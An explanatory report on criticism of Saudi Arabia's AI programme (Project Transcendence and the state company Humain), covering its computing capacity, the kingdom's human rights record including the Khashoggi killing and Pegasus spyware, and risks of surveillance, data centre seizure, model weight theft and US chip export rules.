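# Criticism of Project Transcendence: Saudi AI computing, human rights and AI safety

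## What was planned and what has been built

In November 2024 the press reported that the Saudi state planned to invest up to $100 billion in artificial intelligence (AI) under the name Project Transcendence. Since May 2025 a state company, Humain, has carried out the kingdom's AI programme, building data centres and Arabic language models. Critics object to placing large AI computing capacity under a government that has killed, jailed and spied on its opponents. They also object that Saudi Arabia lacks binding rules on how developers must test, secure or stop powerful AI models, and some fault American AI companies for taking Gulf money. Few of these critics mention Project Transcendence. Most criticise Humain, Saudi Arabia or the Gulf states together. How serious their objections are depends partly on what the kingdom has built.

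### The reports of November 2024

*Saudi Arabia plans $100 billion AI powerhouse to rival UAE tech hub* (Nair, Martin and Ludlow, Bloomberg, November 2024) reported that the kingdom was planning a new state-backed AI entity. Its sources asked for anonymity because the plans were not yet public, and the Saudi government did not immediately comment. The entity would invest in data centres and startups, recruit talent to the kingdom and encourage technology companies to commit resources there. It would be modelled on Alat, a manufacturing fund with $100 billion of capital from the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both Alat and PIF. Saudi officials wanted a national champion at least as big as G42, the AI conglomerate in neighbouring Abu Dhabi. The sources thought the final amount could be $50 billion to $100 billion,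 so the $100 billion usually cited for the project is the top of their range.

It does not seem to have announced anything under that name since, at least in English. Rumours of a launch had circulated a week earlier at the Future Investment Initiative, an annual conference in Riyadh, but Middle East AI News' *Saudi government plans $100 billion AI and data infrastructure group* noted that no announcement had come. Other outlets soon wrote as though one had. Verdict wrote that Saudi Arabia "has announced plans" for the project, citing only Bloomberg's anonymous sources. Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia’s AI and Tech Innovation Drive* said the kingdom had already "launched" it.

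At that Riyadh conference, on 30 October 2024, PIF and Google announced an AI hub near Dammam, on the Gulf coast, with Google's chips and cloud software and joint research on Arabic language models. This has been mistaken for a joint unveiling of Project Transcendence. Google Cloud (2024) and PIF published nearly identical releases about the hub, and neither includes the name Project Transcendence or a $100 billion budget. The largest sum in them is $71 billion, a consultancy's estimate, commissioned by Google Cloud, of what the hub could add to Saudi GDP over eight years. The confusion probably comes from the Bloomberg article itself, because some of its sources thought the hub might become the starting point for the broader initiative. One source put the two partners' planned investment in the hub at $5 billion to $10 billion, at most a tenth of the $100 billion reported for Project Transcendence.

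### Humain and its money

Six months later, in May 2025, the crown prince launched Humain and became its chairman. The Middle East Institute noted that the announcement came a day before President Trump landed in Riyadh. Humain does much of what Bloomberg's sources had described. It builds data centres, plans to fund startups and works with large American technology firms. Treating it as the successor to Project Transcendence is an inference from that resemblance, and the $100 billion figure does not apply to Humain.

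PIF originally owned the whole company. On 1 November 2026, PIF closed a deal that gave 49% to Saudi Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, and kept 51% for itself. Abdel Azim (2026) reports in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* that Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing and other digital assets.

The deal is part of a wider search for money beyond PIF, which Hancock (2026) described for Fortune in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has begun preparing to list the company's shares in both Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Humain also wants to raise $2.5 billion for a data centre fund. One adviser told Hancock that PIF now insists its companies "must reduce their draw on the sovereign". Another thought Humain also wanted American investors because they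 would help it keep its access to American chips, which need a US export licence.

So far, though, much of the new money has come from other arms of the same state, including Aramco and the National Infrastructure Fund. The fund signed loans to Humain worth up to $667 million in November 2026. Together with Aramco's cash, these loans come to about $3.3 billion, or roughly 3% of the $100 billion reported in 2024. This comparison understates the programme because it leaves out PIF's spending on Humain and what partners will spend on their own equipment. Still, it suggests that $100 billion is not a reliable figure for Humain's budget.

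### How much computing power there is

"Compute" means the processing capacity of specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). AI developers need it both to train models and to run them for users. In training, they run enormous amounts of text and other data through a model and gradually adjust its internal numbers until its predictions improve. For the most capable models, this takes tens of thousands of chips or more, working together for weeks or months. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training. Running a trained model for users also takes chips, but a developer can spread the work over smaller sites. "Frontier compute" refers to the large clusters that the most capable models require. The industry measures these clusters in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts) because electricity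 is a hard limit on their size.

Saudi Arabia's communications ministry, MCIT, reported 68 MW of operating data centre capacity in 2021, 440 MW in 2025 and 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, a nearly sevenfold increase. But these figures cover every kind of data centre, and demand comes from ordinary cloud computing and digital services as well as AI. More than 20 companies had built over 60 data centres by April 2026, according to Arab News' *Saudi data center capacity expands sixfold since Vision 2030 launch* (2026).

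Humain's confirmed share is tiny. When it opened its Nvidia-powered cloud at the start of September 2026, the platform had 1.1 MW in operation, with 35.1 MW planned by 2027, according to Sharikat Mubasher (2026). Humain's next order of similar Nvidia chips is for about 6,000 chips using 14 MW. At that ratio, 1.1 MW would power fewer than 500 chips. The 1.1 MW covers only this platform. Humain and AMD, Nvidia's main rival, announced on 31 August that their first systems in the kingdom had gone live, Fast Company Middle East reported. Even so, a year earlier Amin had expected data centres in Riyadh and Dammam to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025).

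The largest project with a confirmed start is at Oxagon, the industrial city of the Neom development on the Red Sea. Humain and a developer, DataVolt, have begun building the first 100 MW there, part of a 360 MW phase on a campus that may eventually reach 1.5 GW. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) gives 2028 as the date for the first 100 MW, while Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that operations will start in phases from late 2027. Both schedules are less ambitious than the original one. When Neom and DataVolt signed their first agreement in February 2025, they expected 1.5 GW to be operating by 2028.

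The targets are far larger. Hancock gives them as 1.9 GW by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034, and PIF and Aramco raised the 2030 figure to 3 GW in their joint statement of November 2026. Much of this capacity would presumably be at a 6 GW campus that Humain plans about 130 km east of Riyadh, for which MEED Projects' *Humain* listed progress as zero in May 2026. Humain is securing electricity well ahead of the computers that would use it. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $373 million of the November loans will pay for substations and power lines sized for as much as 1 GW, and up to $293 million will buy chips for about 25 MW.

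The research group Epoch AI puts the IT power of Colossus 2, an American data centre run by Elon Musk's company xAI, at somewhat over 900 MW. All the data centres in Saudi Arabia together have a capacity of 467 MW, about half as much. The real gap may be wider, because IT power covers only what the computers draw, whereas the ministry's "operational capacity" could also include cooling and other overheads. The Saudi capacity is also spread over dozens of buildings, so nobody could use it as a single training cluster.

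Frontier compute is not concentrated in Saudi Arabia today, and critics who write as if it were are describing Humain's targets. Within its region, the kingdom still trails Abu Dhabi in investment and infrastructure, according to Dent's *Saudi AI Ambitions Create a U.S. Opening* (2026). The targets do deserve attention. At 1.9 GW, Humain would have about twice the present capacity of Colossus 2, and at 6 GW more than six times, though American sites will presumably have grown by then too. Humain's schedules have slipped often enough that these figures are better read as ambitions than as forecasts. Some objections also depend less on size, since a government needs far less compute to run an existing model on its citizens' data than a company needs to train a new one.

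### Who owns, runs and uses the chips

Humain's main supplier is Nvidia. In May 2025 Nvidia announced that Humain would build as much as 500 MW of capacity over five years, beginning with a supercomputer of 18,000 chips. By November 2025 the plan had grown to as many as 600,000 chips over three years, but Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* reported that some would go to sites in the United States, so the Saudi total would be smaller. AMD and the network company Cisco are working with Humain on a further 1 GW by 2030.

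Many of the named customers are foreign. The largest planned customer is xAI, which would be the first customer of a 500 MW Saudi site. The evidence for that detail is thin, as it comes from Nvidia Tracker, a small website that follows Nvidia's deals, but Dent also counts the company, under its newer name SpaceXAI, among Humain's partners. She also lists a 250 MW data centre with the American firm Together AI and a 50 MW zone with Amazon. At Oxagon, the Dutch cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW, half the capacity under construction there. The Saudi state is also a customer. Middle East AI News reported that the Ministry of Commerce was among the first users of the Nvidia cloud, for business registration, inspections and detecting commercial fraud.

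"Saudi compute" can therefore mean several things, and much of the argument over it concerns four roles that different parties may hold. The owner of the site controls the land, the building and physical access to the machines. The owner of the chips decides whether to sell or move them. The operator runs the systems day to day and manages their security, which matters a great deal if a customer's model weights are stored on them. The user decides what the chips compute. These roles are already split at Oxagon, Neom's industrial city, which leases the land to DataVolt. DataVolt and Humain are developing the data centre, and Nebius would take capacity to serve its own clients.

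The public usually learns little of this, and Humain's latest expansion is an example. In October 2026 the company announced plans for up to 84 MW of new Nvidia capacity, about 27,000 chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports a first phase of 14 MW of current Nvidia chips, then 70 MW of the next generation, with 50 MW for an American customer and 20 MW for Humain's own cloud. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name the customer. The 70 MW still depends on final agreements, with a target of mid-2027. Humain has not said whether the 84 MW counts towards its earlier promises or adds to them.

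| Role | The 50 MW for the American customer | The 20 MW for Humain's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the site | Not public; the site is in Saudi Arabia | Not public; the site is in Saudi Arabia |
| Owner of the chips | Not public | Probably Humain |
| Operator | Not public | Humain |
| User | An unnamed American company | Humain's cloud customers, who already include a Saudi ministry |

If the plan goes ahead, about 60% of the new capacity will be in Saudi Arabia but used by an American company. The 20 MW is more relevant to fears that the Saudi government will train or run its own models. For the 50 MW, the concern would be what the Saudi state could do to a foreign company's machines, or to the model weights on them, once they are inside its borders. How serious that concern is depends on who owns and operates the chips, which Humain has not disclosed.

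## The documented record: Khashoggi, jailed critics and surveillance

The risk to foreign companies and Saudi users from computers in Saudi Arabia depends partly on how the Saudi state has treated its critics and their data. Most of the evidence is older than Humain. It comes from a UN inquiry, intelligence agencies, American and English courts, and researchers who examined hacked phones, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

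### The killing of Jamal Khashoggi

Jamal Khashoggi was a Saudi journalist who had moved to the United States and criticised the crown prince in his Washington Post column. On 2 October 2018 he went to the Saudi consulate in Istanbul for papers he needed to marry his fiancée, Hatice Cengiz, who waited outside. Saudi agents killed and dismembered him there. After more than two weeks of denials, the Saudi government admitted that he had died in the consulate. Since then, the dispute has mostly been about who authorised the operation.

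Agnès Callamard, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, opened her own inquiry in January 2019. Rights groups and some governments had called for a UN-led investigation, but the UN had not formally demanded one. She concluded in the UN Human Rights Council's *Annex to the Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2019) that Khashoggi's death was an extrajudicial killing for which the Saudi state was responsible. That conclusion holds regardless of who gave the order, because under human rights law a state is responsible for its officials' acts even when they exceed their instructions. She also found credible evidence that warranted investigating the crown prince's individual liability, but NDTV quoted her caveat that "no conclusion is made as to guilt". Physical evidence was scarce. Turkish investigators first entered the consulate on 15 October, for six hours, and Callamard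 found signs that someone had thoroughly cleaned the scene. Rappler reported that Adel al-Jubeir, the Saudi minister of state for foreign affairs, rejected her report as contradictory and unfounded.

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence concluded in *Assessing the Saudi Government's Role in the Killing of Jamal Khashoggi* (2021) that Mohammed bin Salman "approved an operation in Istanbul, Turkey to capture or kill" Khashoggi. The first Trump administration had kept this assessment from the public for over a year, according to Axios' *U.S. releases report finding Saudi prince approved Khashoggi operation* (2021).

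ODNI's published reasoning is circumstantial. The crown prince had held absolute control of the security and intelligence services since 2017. Seven of the fifteen men sent to Istanbul belonged to a bodyguard unit that answers only to him and had already taken part in operations against dissidents. Others worked for or with a Royal Court media centre under his adviser Saud al-Qahtani, who had publicly claimed to make no decisions without the crown prince's approval. ODNI thought it highly unlikely that such people would have acted without his authorisation. The declassified text contains no intercepted order or witness to one, though the agencies may hold unreleased evidence. ODNI also did not know how far in advance officials had decided to harm Khashoggi, or whether the participants knew beforehand that he would die. The claim that the crown prince approved the operation is therefore well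 supported, but critics often write that he "ordered the murder", which is a stronger claim than ODNI made.

The Saudi trials did little to settle the question. In December 2019 a Riyadh court convicted eight of eleven defendants and sentenced five of them to death, according to Amnesty International's *Saudi Arabia* (2019). Khashoggi's sons later said they had pardoned the killers. Dawn's *Saudi court scraps 5 death sentences over Khashoggi murder, jails 8* (2020) reports that the final ruling replaced the death sentences with 20 years in prison and gave the other three men 7 to 10 years. The authorities did not name any of the eight. Callamard had already objected that the trial was closed and that diplomats could observe only if they agreed not to disclose the details.

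The crown prince denies ordering Khashoggi's killing. When the American programme *60 Minutes* asked him in 2019 whether he had, he answered "Absolutely not", but he accepted responsibility as the country's leader. Good Morning America reported that the Saudi government has blamed a rogue team of agents.

In November 2025 the crown prince visited the White House for the first time in more than seven years. President Trump told reporters that the crown prince "knew nothing about it", referring to Khashoggi's killing. In *US intelligence report on journalist's murder contradicts Trump's defense*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Jacobson (2025) compared this statement with the ODNI assessment. Two Middle East specialists told him that the assessment was still the generally accepted account, and the White House did not answer his inquiry. The American position had changed with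 no new public evidence to explain it. At the same meeting the crown prince called the killing "a huge mistake" and claimed that Saudi Arabia had investigated it properly and improved its system to prevent another. In May 2026 a Paris appeal court accepted complaints from TRIAL International and Reporters Without Borders, Cyprus Mail (2026) reported, and a French judge now leads an inquiry into torture and enforced disappearance in the case.

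This bears on AI because the crown prince, whom ODNI named, chairs both Humain and its majority owner, PIF. Human Rights Watch (2024) also found that a PIF company, Sky Prime Aviation, owned the two planes that carried the agents to Istanbul. Documents that Human Rights Watch (2024) described a month later show an adviser to the crown prince ordering the transfer of 20 companies, including Sky Prime, to PIF in 2017. The state had seized the companies in an "anti-corruption" campaign.

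Human Rights Watch concludes that PIF "facilitated" abuses including Khashoggi's murder. That word may suggest too much, since owning the planes does not show that anyone at the fund knew what the flights were for. The point about control seems stronger, because if the crown prince wanted Humain's help against a critic, few if any people in the kingdom would have the power to refuse him.

### Agents inside Twitter

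Saudi officials have already paid for access to a technology company's user data. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. In December 2014 a Saudi official met him in London and gave him a watch that he later valued at $42,000. Abouammo then began looking up private information on several accounts, including at least one that belonged to an influential critic of the royal family. The official also sent two payments of $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father.

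These details come from trial evidence described in the US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*. The department said the official headed the private office of a royal who was then a minister of state and later became defence minister and deputy crown prince. It did not name the royal, but the description fits Mohammed bin Salman.

A San Francisco jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, conspiracy, fraud, money laundering and falsifying a record. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court overturned only the falsification conviction, because prosecutors had tried him in California over a fake invoice he had created in Seattle. The foreign-agent and fraud convictions were not at issue, according to the Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*.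 Abouammo had left prison a year before the ruling.

His co-defendant Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer, allegedly accessed far more user data. The criminal complaint, quoted in WNYC's *2 Former Twitter Employees Charged With Spying For Saudi Arabia*, accuses him of accessing data on over 6,000 users in six months of 2015. Saudi law enforcement had already sent Twitter emergency disclosure requests for at least 33 of those users. Alzabarah fled to Saudi Arabia, so no court has tested the allegation.

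Twitter was an American company and Abouammo worked in San Francisco, so Saudi officials did not need servers on their own soil to reach this data. Critics who treat a data centre's location as decisive tend to overlook this. But the officials had to recruit insiders, one of whom went to prison. Someone who handed over data inside the kingdom at the government's request would not face that risk.

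### Pegasus and the al-Masarir judgment

One of the accounts Alzabarah allegedly accessed belonged to Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada who later became close to Khashoggi. In 2018 Abdulaziz was also a target of Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group says it sells only to state bodies. Pegasus can copy everything stored on a phone, track its location, record calls and switch on its microphone and camera. It can infect a phone when the owner clicks a link in a message, and sometimes without any click.

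The fullest public account of the Saudi operation is the London High Court's judgment in *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (Saini, 2026). Its technical evidence came from Bill Marczak of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab. Marczak had clicked on Pegasus links under controlled conditions and learned how the spyware's servers responded. He then found 1,091 servers whose responses marked them as part of a newer Pegasus network, and sorted them into 36 groups, each apparently serving one government customer.

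He called one of these customers KINGDOM. Several facts suggested that it was Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia had bought Pegasus in 2017, and all six publicly known targets of KINGDOM had a clear Saudi connection. They included an Amnesty International researcher and Ben Hubbard, a journalist who was writing a book about the crown prince. KINGDOM was also the only operator with likely infections inside Saudi Arabia. This evidence is circumstantial, but it is hard to think of another government that would have chosen those targets.

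Ghanem al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist who has lived in Britain since 2003, was one of the six. In June 2018 he clicked links in three text messages, one disguised as a DHL delivery notice. The links led to the same installation server as those sent to Abdulaziz and two other targets. Both of his iPhones later failed to install system updates, which Pegasus blocks to protect itself.

Marczak also used DNS cache probing. When a phone looks up a server's address, its internet provider stores the answer for a short time, and a researcher can check for it. He found that at least one device on a British Telecom connection was regularly contacting KINGDOM's servers between July and September 2018, while al-Masarir's phones were using British Telecom wifi. British Telecom has many other customers, so this proves little on its own, and the text messages are better evidence.

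Two men followed al-Masarir from a London café on 31 August 2018, and one punched him in the face. Saini held Saudi Arabia responsible for the assault too. The evidence is thinner than for the hacking and consists mainly of motive, signs of planning such as an attacker's earpiece, and a supposed bystander's boast that "we run the police".

In January 2026 Saini awarded al-Masarir damages of £3,025,662.83, according to his law firm, Leigh Day (2026). Freedom House welcomed the ruling in *TNR Watch* (2026) as a victory for victims of digital transnational repression, meaning a government's use of technology against its critics abroad.

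Saini gave summary judgment, deciding the case without a full trial because Saudi Arabia had no real prospect of defending it. Saudi Arabia had stopped taking part, so nobody argued its side at the hearing. But its lawyers were still contesting the claim in 2022, when another judge, Julian Knowles, found it probably responsible for both the hacking and the assault. Saudi Arabia appealed on state immunity but did not challenge his factual findings. It had paid none of the costs that the courts ordered, and Saini thought al-Masarir would probably have to enforce the judgment abroad.

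NSO's chief executive denied in 2019 that anyone had used the company's products against Khashoggi himself. Spyware on Abdulaziz's phone could still have exposed his messages with Khashoggi, although the High Court made no finding that the spyware contributed to the killing.

### Prison for online speech

Inside the kingdom, the state can arrest people for what they post. Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, received a 34-year sentence on appeal in 2022 for tweets supporting jailed activists. Later rulings cut the term, and she was among at least 44 prisoners released between December 2024 and February 2025, according to *Saudi Arabia*, Human Rights Watch's annual review of events in 2025. Freed prisoners still face travel bans and surveillance. The authorities arrested Manahel al-Otaibi, a fitness instructor, in 2022 for supporting women's rights on social media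 and posting photos of herself without an abaya, the traditional robe. A court later sentenced her to 11 years, and she remained in prison after these releases.

The releases are the main sign of improvement, but the same review describes much that got worse. Saudi Arabia executed at least 322 people in 2025 up to early December, more than in any previous year. At least 198 of those executed by October had been convicted of nonviolent drug offences, so the total is not a count of political executions. But in June, after a secret trial, the state executed Turki al-Jasser, a journalist known for exposing royal corruption.

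### What new data centres could add

Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed a case of Saudi authorities using Humain's systems for repression. This is weak reassurance, because Humain's Nvidia cloud opened only in September 2026 and its misuse would be harder to detect than Pegasus was. Marczak could examine al-Masarir's phones, but a government analysing records on its own servers would leave nothing on the victim's device.

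Rights groups' criticism of Humain is therefore mostly about what could happen. ADHRB's *US-Saudi AI Deal and the Dangers of AI Surveillance in Saudi Arabia* (2025) objected to the sale of 18,000 Nvidia chips to Humain while Saudi Arabia's AI market was unregulated. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights, in *In the "AI race" human rights should not be left behind* (2025), cited Humain as an example of Gulf AI investment that sidesteps human rights. The new computing capacity could help the state watch people in at least three ways, and the evidence for each differs.

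The best documented risk is legal access to data stored in the kingdom. HURIGHTS OSAKA (2025) points out that data falls under the jurisdiction of the country that hosts it. Each new data centre in the kingdom therefore puts more data within reach of Saudi law. Human Rights Watch interprets the kingdom's data protection and anti-cybercrime laws as letting state agencies obtain data for vaguely defined "security reasons". The Twitter and Pegasus cases make it reasonable to infer that agencies would use this power against critics. Encryption would help customers who keep the keys outside the kingdom, but much less if the operator in Saudi Arabia holds them.

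This was the main issue in an earlier dispute over American cloud companies. In 2021 Access Now, Human Rights Watch and dozens of other groups and individuals called on Google to halt its planned cloud region in Saudi Arabia. Google answered that it had commissioned an independent human rights assessment and acted on the results, but did not specify what it had changed. It opened the region in Dammam in 2023.

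Human Rights Watch (2023) also asked Microsoft to suspend a similar plan. Microsoft cited its commitment to the Trusted Cloud Principles, an industry code on government requests for data, but kept part of its reply off the record. Access Now asked Amazon's cloud business detailed questions about its Saudi region and found the answer "brief, inadequate, and dismissive". The companies may have good safeguards, but they have published too little for outsiders to check them.

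The Saudi government does not seem to have replied to these groups directly. The closest it has come to an answer on privacy is its data protection law, which Human Rights Watch considers part of the problem.

A second possibility is access to people's conversations with Humain Chat, the chatbot Humain launched in August 2025. People tell chatbots about their health, religion and politics, and an ordinary chatbot service has to process messages in readable form to answer them. Humain is a state company chaired by the crown prince, so officials would not need to bribe an engineer to get those messages. There is no public evidence that officials have read users' conversations, and how much they could learn would depend on what Humain stores and for how long.

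The state could also use AI to analyse data it already has. SMEX (2025), a digital rights group, argues that Gulf governments gain unimpeded access to huge amounts of personal data as they move health, housing and other services online. Humain sells tools for analysing such data. The Ministry of Commerce already uses Humain's cloud for routine work, and the company is targeting other public bodies through a partnership with the Saudi firm MOZN (Arab News, *Humain invests in Saudi AI firm MOZN to develop enterprise AI solutions*, 2026). These are ordinary government uses, and a turn to political surveillance is so far conjecture.

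Such surveillance would not take much new equipment, however. Human Rights Watch reports that Saudi authorities detained a British citizen, Ahmed al-Doush, over social media activity that was years old. How they found it is not public, but language models can now search large archives for such posts using little computing power. Humain's Nvidia cloud already has 1.1 MW, which may well be enough.

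## Arguments about computing power under an authoritarian government

Other objections concern what an authoritarian government could do with much more computing power than Humain has today, or with a foreign company's machines in its territory. Nobody has publicly shown any of this happening in Saudi Arabia, so the objections are based on reasoning and the text of laws and export rules.

### Repression that needs fewer people

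Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that an autocracy with capable enough AI could be more repressive than any today and much harder to overthrow. He reasons that rulers need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people will refuse to do the worst things, whereas AI could do much of their work without refusing.

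He has in mind AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for days or weeks and runs as millions of copies. A government could use it to control swarms of armed drones. It could also read a whole country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so openly. The number of copies depends on the number of chips, so the size of a data centre matters to this argument.

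The Saudi record only partly fits the argument that AI would remove the check that reluctant officials place on repression. The state found agents for the Khashoggi operation and carried out a record number of executions in 2025, so reluctant officials do not seem to have protected its known critics much. But it probably lacks the staff to read everything that some 35 million residents write, and AI could make a large difference to that surveillance. Police will still have to make the arrests, at least until the drones described in Amodei's essay exist.

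An AI company can also refuse to serve a government that uses its models this way. But refusing doesn't help if the government runs a model itself, and several developers publish capable models that anyone can download. The argument therefore applies mainly to chips that Humain or the Saudi state uses. Chips that an American company owns and runs in the kingdom for its own customers help the Saudi police no more than chips in the United States would.

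Amodei seems less worried about data centres outside democracies than the rest of his essay might suggest. He ranks non-democratic countries with large data centres third among four groups that worry him, after the Chinese Communist Party and democracies competitive in AI, and ahead of AI companies. He names no Gulf state. Most of these countries do not develop leading models, and he notes that hosting such models does not enable a country to improve on them.

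In a footnote he adds that these data centres pose little risk unless they are very large, and that they could help democracies compete with China. On balance he still advises caution about placing very large ones where the rule of law is weak. Humain's 1.1 MW cloud is hardly very large, but the Oxagon campus would be if it ever reached its planned 1.5 GW.

### Seizing a data centre, or threatening to

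Amodei fears that a government in one of these countries might seize the machines and use the AI running on them for its own ends. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had raised the same possibility in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay on the race to build AI that surpasses humans. He was writing about Middle Eastern dictatorships in general, a year before Humain existed.

A host state controls the land, the police and usually the power supply, and a company with much of its computing there cannot quickly move it. Aschenbrenner thought such a state might seize the machines when the AI race intensified, and that even an unspoken threat to do so would leave the technology subject to a dictator's whims.

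Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, issued in April 2025, is meant to reassure foreign companies but would leave this power in place. It would create "data embassies", data centres in the kingdom where a foreign country's law applies. But the Saudi Council of Ministers could end any of these arrangements for reasons of safety, national security or sovereignty, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. The legal privileges would then last for an agreed period or up to 120 days, depending on the type of site. That might be long enough to move data elsewhere, but probably not to find space and electricity for tens of thousands of chips.

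CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) adds that a break in diplomatic relations could end an arrangement. When a Saudi-registered company runs the site for foreign customers, the authorities could step in at any time if they saw a threat to national interests.

However, an open seizure looks unlikely as long as the kingdom needs each new generation of American chips. Humain depends on American chips and software, and it would almost certainly lose its export licences after a seizure. The seized chips would be outdated within a few years, with no replacements. A seizure would also scare off other foreign investors.

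The state would lose less by using permits or electricity to put pressure on a company. The effect would depend on how much of the company's computing was in the kingdom. Losing 50 MW would be an inconvenience for a large American developer, while losing a gigawatt could delay its next model.

American ownership does not remove this risk, because the site is still in Saudi Arabia. An American operator could at least wipe the machines remotely, which would leave the state with hardware but no models.

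A company can also lose a data centre without any decision by the host government. During the US-Iran war of 2026, Amazon reported that drone strikes had damaged three of its data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. American ownership and friendly governments did not protect them. None of the three was in Saudi Arabia, and Hancock reports that in September Humain considered its schedule on track despite the war. But Iran can also strike Saudi Arabia, and data centres are large, fixed and easy to find. A developer can keep copies of its data in another country, but rebuilding a destroyed training cluster would take many months.

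### Copying model weights

An operator has to load a model's weights onto the chips to run it. Someone who controls the machines, or the staff who manage them, may be able to copy the weights. Aschenbrenner worried that weights stolen in the Middle East could end up in China. Theft is in one respect worse than a seizure, because the owner may never notice it and later sanctions can't recover the weights.

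Much of this risk exists in every country. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, lists 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights, many of which do not depend on where the data centre is. Saudi officials reached Twitter's user data in San Francisco through an employee. A site in the kingdom would also give them easier physical access to the machines and legal power over the people who work there.

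Recent Nvidia chips can keep an AI model's weights encrypted outside the chip, and the model's owner can withhold the key from any machine that fails a security check. This makes copying the weights much harder, though researchers with physical access to servers have defeated similar protections.

Who operates the chips matters a great deal. If Humain does, its customers entrust their most valuable files to a company whose chairman is the crown prince. If an American company runs them with its own staff and keys, the Saudi state would have to break in or recruit an insider to get those files. Customers can also limit the damage by running only older or openly published models in the kingdom. A stolen model would lose much of its value once newer ones overtook it, but it could still be useful for surveillance or hacking for months before then.

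### Competing to concede

A company that recognises all these risks may still make a deal with a Gulf state because it expects a competitor to accept and pull ahead if it refuses. Leading models need enormous amounts of electricity and money, and the Gulf states offer both. Each company may therefore agree to terms that all of them would reject if they could act together. Amodei made a version of this argument in a leaked 2025 memo to his staff about Gulf investment.

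Saudi Arabia is offering AI companies computing capacity, capital and market access (Arab News, *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access*, 2026). Humain is planning a venture fund of $10 billion or more, but its chief executive, Tareq Amin, says it will invest only in companies that commit to using Saudi data centres for part of their computing or to establishing a workforce in the kingdom. "We don't do passive investments," Hancock quotes him as saying.

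On their own, these terms are ordinary industrial policy, since many governments want local jobs in return for their money. To support the argument, critics would need to show that companies are giving up something more important, such as control over security or the freedom to refuse a government customer. Amin's stated conditions include nothing like that, though private contracts might. The kingdom's bargaining position is also not yet strong. Hancock's article suggests that Humain may struggle to find enough customers for what it plans to build.

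The argument applies even if an American company would own and run the chips, because agreeing to put them in Saudi Arabia may itself be the concession. One company cannot solve the problem by being cautious, because a rival can take its place, but a rule that binds every company could. The US government already has such a rule for American chips.

### American chip licences

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department required an export licence for advanced AI chips going to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and many other countries, partly to stop the chips reaching China. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that officials were slowing large sales to the Gulf while they reviewed the security risks. The Biden administration extended the licence requirement worldwide in January 2025, shortly before it left office.

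In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce that extension. The department kept enforcing the licence requirement for several groups of countries, as Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) confirms, and Saudi Arabia is in one of them. The 18,000 chips that Nvidia promised Humain in May 2025 therefore still needed a licence. Computer Weekly's report that the US had "scrapped export controls" on its most advanced AI chips was wrong for the Gulf.

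The department approved chip exports to Humain and Abu Dhabi's G42 in November 2025, during the crown prince's visit to the US. Business Recorder's *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) gives the limit as the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The department's wording is unclear on whether each company could buy that many or the two had to share them.

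Even if Humain got all 35,000 chips, they would use only about 80 MW, assuming the same power per chip as its current order. That is less than a tenth of the power of Colossus 2. On the day of the approval, Humain announced its plan for up to 600,000 chips. The approval covered at most 6% of that number, although chips for Humain's American sites would not need an export licence.

Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the department's statement in CEO Insights India's *U.S. Authorises Export of Advanced Semiconductors to Saudi and UAE*. The department does not seem to have published them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the requirements restrict who may use the chips and for what, or only where the chips may go.

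The UAE has faced far fewer restrictions since July 2026, when the department moved it into Country Group A:5, a group of mostly American allies. Emirati government agencies, two Emirati AI companies and certain American ones can now receive advanced chips there without a licence, but everyone else in the UAE still needs one. The two Emirati companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status. Saudi Arabia does not have A:5 status, which may help explain why Humain wants American investors.

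The US government trusted the UAE because of its military cooperation, including help in the war with Iran, its investment in America and its controls against smuggling, not because of its human rights record. The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, did cite the UAE's commitment to preventing "diversion and misuse" of American technology, but it was discussing military partnership and export controls.

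In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made the broader case for selling American chips to the Gulf. He argued that refusing Gulf buyers would push them towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. American chips come with American software, and an export licence lets the US set conditions that it could not put on a Chinese sale.

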